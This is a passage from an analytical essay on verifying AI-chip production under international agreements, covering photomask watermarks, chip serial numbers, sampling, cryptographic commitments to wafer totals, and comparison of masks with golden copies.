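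The mask maker adds rows of bumps to the edges of some lines. Each bump sticks out 1 to 50 nm, and the bumps are 1 to 1,000 nm apart. Under a microscope they look like ordinary roughness. The instructions for writing them can go in a separate file, so someone who has only the circuit file won't know where they are. If the maker puts some in every part of the circuit, anyone who replaces part of the pattern will lose the bumps there.

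The bumps print as slightly rough edges on the wafer. The customer, or a representative at the fab, scans those spots with a beam and analyses the reflection. The analysis gives three numbers that depend on the size and spacing of the bumps:

- the correlation length, which is roughly the distance over which the roughness stays similar;
- the root mean square, a measure of its strength;
- a roughness exponent, which depends on how jagged it is at fine scales.

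Adding the three gives a signature, which the customer compares with one it recorded earlier from a chip printed with the genuine mask under controlled conditions. If the signatures match, the representative tells the fab to go ahead, and can test later wafers at random in case somebody changes the mask partway through the order.

The test shows that a wafer came from a mask with the right bumps. It doesn't count wafers, and it doesn't distinguish two plates written from the same files, so it wouldn't reveal an extra copy. It also depends on the customer keeping a secret from the fab, but here the designer and the fab may both be working for the government that is hiding the chips.

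Inspectors could try to keep the locations of the bumps secret by adding the bumps themselves to every declared mask of an accelerator. A wafer of that design without the bumps would then have come from an undeclared mask. Karve and colleagues consider it nearly impossible for an attacker to find all the bumps, because a mask has billions of features. That is reasonable if the attacker has only the mask. But a producer with its own mask shop also has the original circuit file and a machine for comparing a finished plate with its file. Comparing the plate with the original file could reveal many of the bumps, although the smallest might be lost in the noise. The machine that writes the masks could also keep a copy of the inspectors' file.

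Several other proposals resemble this one. The patent *Semiconductor structure for optical validation* describes checking the use of a mask optically, using features placed in the parts of the mask that carry no circuit. *ML-enabled assured microelectronics manufacturing* (Jacob, Damoulakis and colleagues, 2021) proposes catching swapped or added masks by comparing a three-dimensional image of the chip built from its design file with one built from the fab's own measurements during production. An inspector would have to get both the file and the measurements from the producer.

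Bloom and colleagues go furthest towards identifying a mask set. They suggest giving each production run a serial number, which the masks would print on every chip along with a fingerprint of the edit log. One version is a pattern in an unused area of the chip that a laboratory can read by imaging. The other is a small register whose wires have deliberate gaps, which the mask closes for each bit that should read as 1. Anyone with access to the chip's test pins could read the number. Inspectors could use the numbers to sort chips from data centres by mask set. A number missing from the declared list would reveal an undeclared set. A producer could avoid this by copying a declared number onto the undeclared set. Too many chips would then carry that number, but inspectors would have to find a large share of them to notice.

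Unintended marks may be more useful for detecting extra copies. Each plate prints its own small errors on every wafer. If two chips of the same design had different patterns of error in the same places, different plates probably printed them. A laboratory could compare chips from data centres with test prints from the declared plates, and look for chips that matched none of them. Nobody seems to have tested this, and variation between wafers might hide the plates' errors.

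All of these tests work on samples. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) notes that the strongest methods for authenticating a chip often destroy it, so laboratories use them on small samples, high-risk lots or parts that already look suspicious. Sampling is enough if an inspector only wants to know whether hidden chips exist. If 5 percent of chips were hidden, a random sample of 59 would probably include at least one of them, as it would for wafers on the line. At Epoch's assumed prices for the H100, those 59 chips would cost $1.5 million to $1.9 million. However, a random sample requires access to all the chips, and hidden ones are likely to be in hidden data centres.

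### What a producer may legitimately keep secret

A producer may also have good reasons to refuse inspectors. The pattern on a mask is the customer's design, and the number of wafers it has printed roughly indicates the customer's sales. Mask makers treat even sales information as sensitive. Photronics has to tell investors how much it depends on large customers, but its annual report identifies the three largest, which provided 16, 13 and 8 percent of its 2025 revenue, only as Customers A, B and C.

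The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that whether an agreement is workable depends largely on how sensitive the requested information is. Inspectors could reasonably ask for aggregate data on road traffic, but not for state secrets or the formula for Coca-Cola. The group also thinks that many possible AI agreements would be about as verifiable as past agreements on similarly sensitive matters. In sensitivity, the total number of wafers a fab prints is close to the traffic data, an accelerator's layout is close to the Coca-Cola formula, and the wafer count for a single customer is somewhere in between.

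Checking exactly what a chip contains requires access to its confidential design. *Overcoming Data Scarcity and Confidentiality in Hardware Assurance via Synthetic Generation* (2026) explains that full assurance means taking a chip apart, recovering the patterns in the silicon and comparing them with a layout of known origin. The paper proposes a partial solution in which a foundry makes artificial microscope images that heavily distort the real circuit but still resemble real images to a computer. The foundry would train software on them to identify circuit features, then give outside laboratories the software without the design. Software trained only on artificial images did better on real ones than software trained on the small real dataset. However, someone would still have to compare the recovered pattern with the layout, and an inspector would be relying on software trained by the company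 under inspection.

Even powerful customers don't necessarily demand more than a chipmaker's existing data. According to the U.S. Air Force's *MQA Report*, a congressional committee described the Defense Department's strategy in 2022 as a partnership with leading commercial chip companies that relies on data from their existing processes. This approach is sensible when the supplier has every reason to deliver good chips, but it would be a poor way to check a government that might be cheating.

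### Tiers and totals

Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) come closest to a general design for such checks in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, an Oxford Martin working paper. They survey the ways someone could attack a chip between design and manufacture, and conclude that no single countermeasure gives enough protection. They recommend several layers of defence, with the strictest for the chips on which a successful attack would do most harm. Neutral third parties would do the verifying, and companies would share data by methods that protect their secrets. They hope this would let rival countries cooperate on AI.

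They mainly address whether a chip is what its buyer thinks it is, while an output cap requires knowing how many chips there are. Tiers for mask records would extend the earlier idea of reporting full figures for accelerators and a single total for everything else. The fab would also account for every plate in its accelerator sets and keep the retired ones. To stop a fab from hiding accelerators in the total, a neutral engineer could inspect one plate from each of the other sets. This would take a few minutes per design for chips with small dies, and much longer for chiplets that could go into either accelerators or other products.

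The total itself could be checked without revealing any customer's count. One established method is the Pedersen commitment, which works like a sealed envelope that inspectors can add up without opening. For each customer, the fab publishes

C = gⁿ × hʳ

where n is the number of wafers, r is a random number that the fab keeps secret, and g and h are fixed public numbers. The multiplication is done in a kind of arithmetic that makes it infeasible to work back to n. Multiplying two such values gives

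C₁ × C₂ = g^(n₁+n₂) × h^(r₁+r₂)

which is a commitment to the sum. Suppose that three customers ordered 12,000, 30,000 and 58,000 wafers. The fab would announce a total of 100,000 and the sum of its three random numbers, and inspectors could confirm that the total was right without learning who ordered what. The fab would also have to prove that no count was negative, since otherwise it could cancel 4,000 hidden wafers with an imaginary customer who had ordered minus 4,000. Such proofs exist and are cheap.

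The arithmetic only protects the figures that the fab enters. It can't show that the fab included every customer, so inspectors would have to compare the total with something physical, such as deliveries of blank wafers or scanner capacity.

Finding a neutral third party may be harder than working out the mathematics. An engineer who inspected photomasks at both TSMC and SMIC would learn things about Nvidia that Huawei would pay a great deal to know, and vice versa.

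### Matching a mask to a design that inspectors can't see

The remaining question is whether an inspector could confirm that a mask belongs to a declared design without looking at the circuit. Part of this is easy, because the design-file fingerprints described earlier would also work for mask files. The designer would deposit a fingerprint for each of the 89 masks, and the writing machine would recompute it when the shop loaded the file. If the two matched, the shop would be writing the declared pattern. SEMI's *Silicon Provenance* recommends such cryptographic links between design files, manufacturing data and finished chips, with independent audits. Cankaya wants TSMC to use the same tool for its list of chips.

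Inspectors would have to track many fingerprints, because even without a design revision, a fab that improves its correction software will produce a new file with an entirely different fingerprint from the same circuit. They would have to accept the designer's word that the circuit hadn't changed, or see a proof that the new file came from the old design. Computing such a proof for a file this large would probably be impractical today. *BlindMarket* (2026) uses cryptography on a smaller problem. It lets a buyer of a ready-made circuit block check the block's properties before paying, without seeing the design or relying on a trusted third party. It also warns that adding identifying marks to a circuit can alter its logic and interfere with the checks, which is a drawback of Bloom and colleagues' register.

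Verification is harder once the shop has written the mask. No two measurements of a physical object agree to the last bit, so nobody can compute a fingerprint from the finished mask that matches the declared file's. The inspector would have to rely on a machine that compares the mask with the file and reports only whether they match.

Nuclear inspectors have worked on the same problem, because they want to confirm that an object is a real warhead without learning how it is built. One approach compares it with a "golden copy", a warhead that both sides have agreed is genuine. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) describes an instrument for this that processes its signal with about 500 separate resistors, transistors and other parts, all large enough for either side to X-ray or test on a bench. But the paper doesn't explain how to certify these parts or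 how to authenticate the detector and power supplies.

Inspectors might struggle to trust a mask inspection machine that belongs to the company under inspection, because it has powerful computers, its manufacturer's software and a database of every customer's patterns. They might bring their own machine, but the fab would worry that it was recording the circuits. Both sides could find it easier to trust a simpler instrument that compared two plates optically and reported only how much they differed. The reference would be a set of plates that the designer had deposited under joint seal. Building such an instrument for features tens of nanometres wide would require research, and it would have to tolerate the growth that forms on used plates and the damage from cleaning them.

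A perfect match with the golden copy proves that a mask carries the declared pattern, but someone still has to establish once that this pattern is for a phone processor and not an accelerator. For a large die, the size and number of dies on the plate would almost be enough to show this without revealing the circuit. For a chiplet, someone would have to look at the design or test a finished chip.

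A match between a mask and its declared design file doesn't rule out a second copy of the mask. A mask shop could write two identical masks from the declared file, and the producer could use one in a scanner that inspectors never visit. Both masks would pass the comparison, and inspectors would learn of the second only from the blank's supplier or from the chips printed with it.
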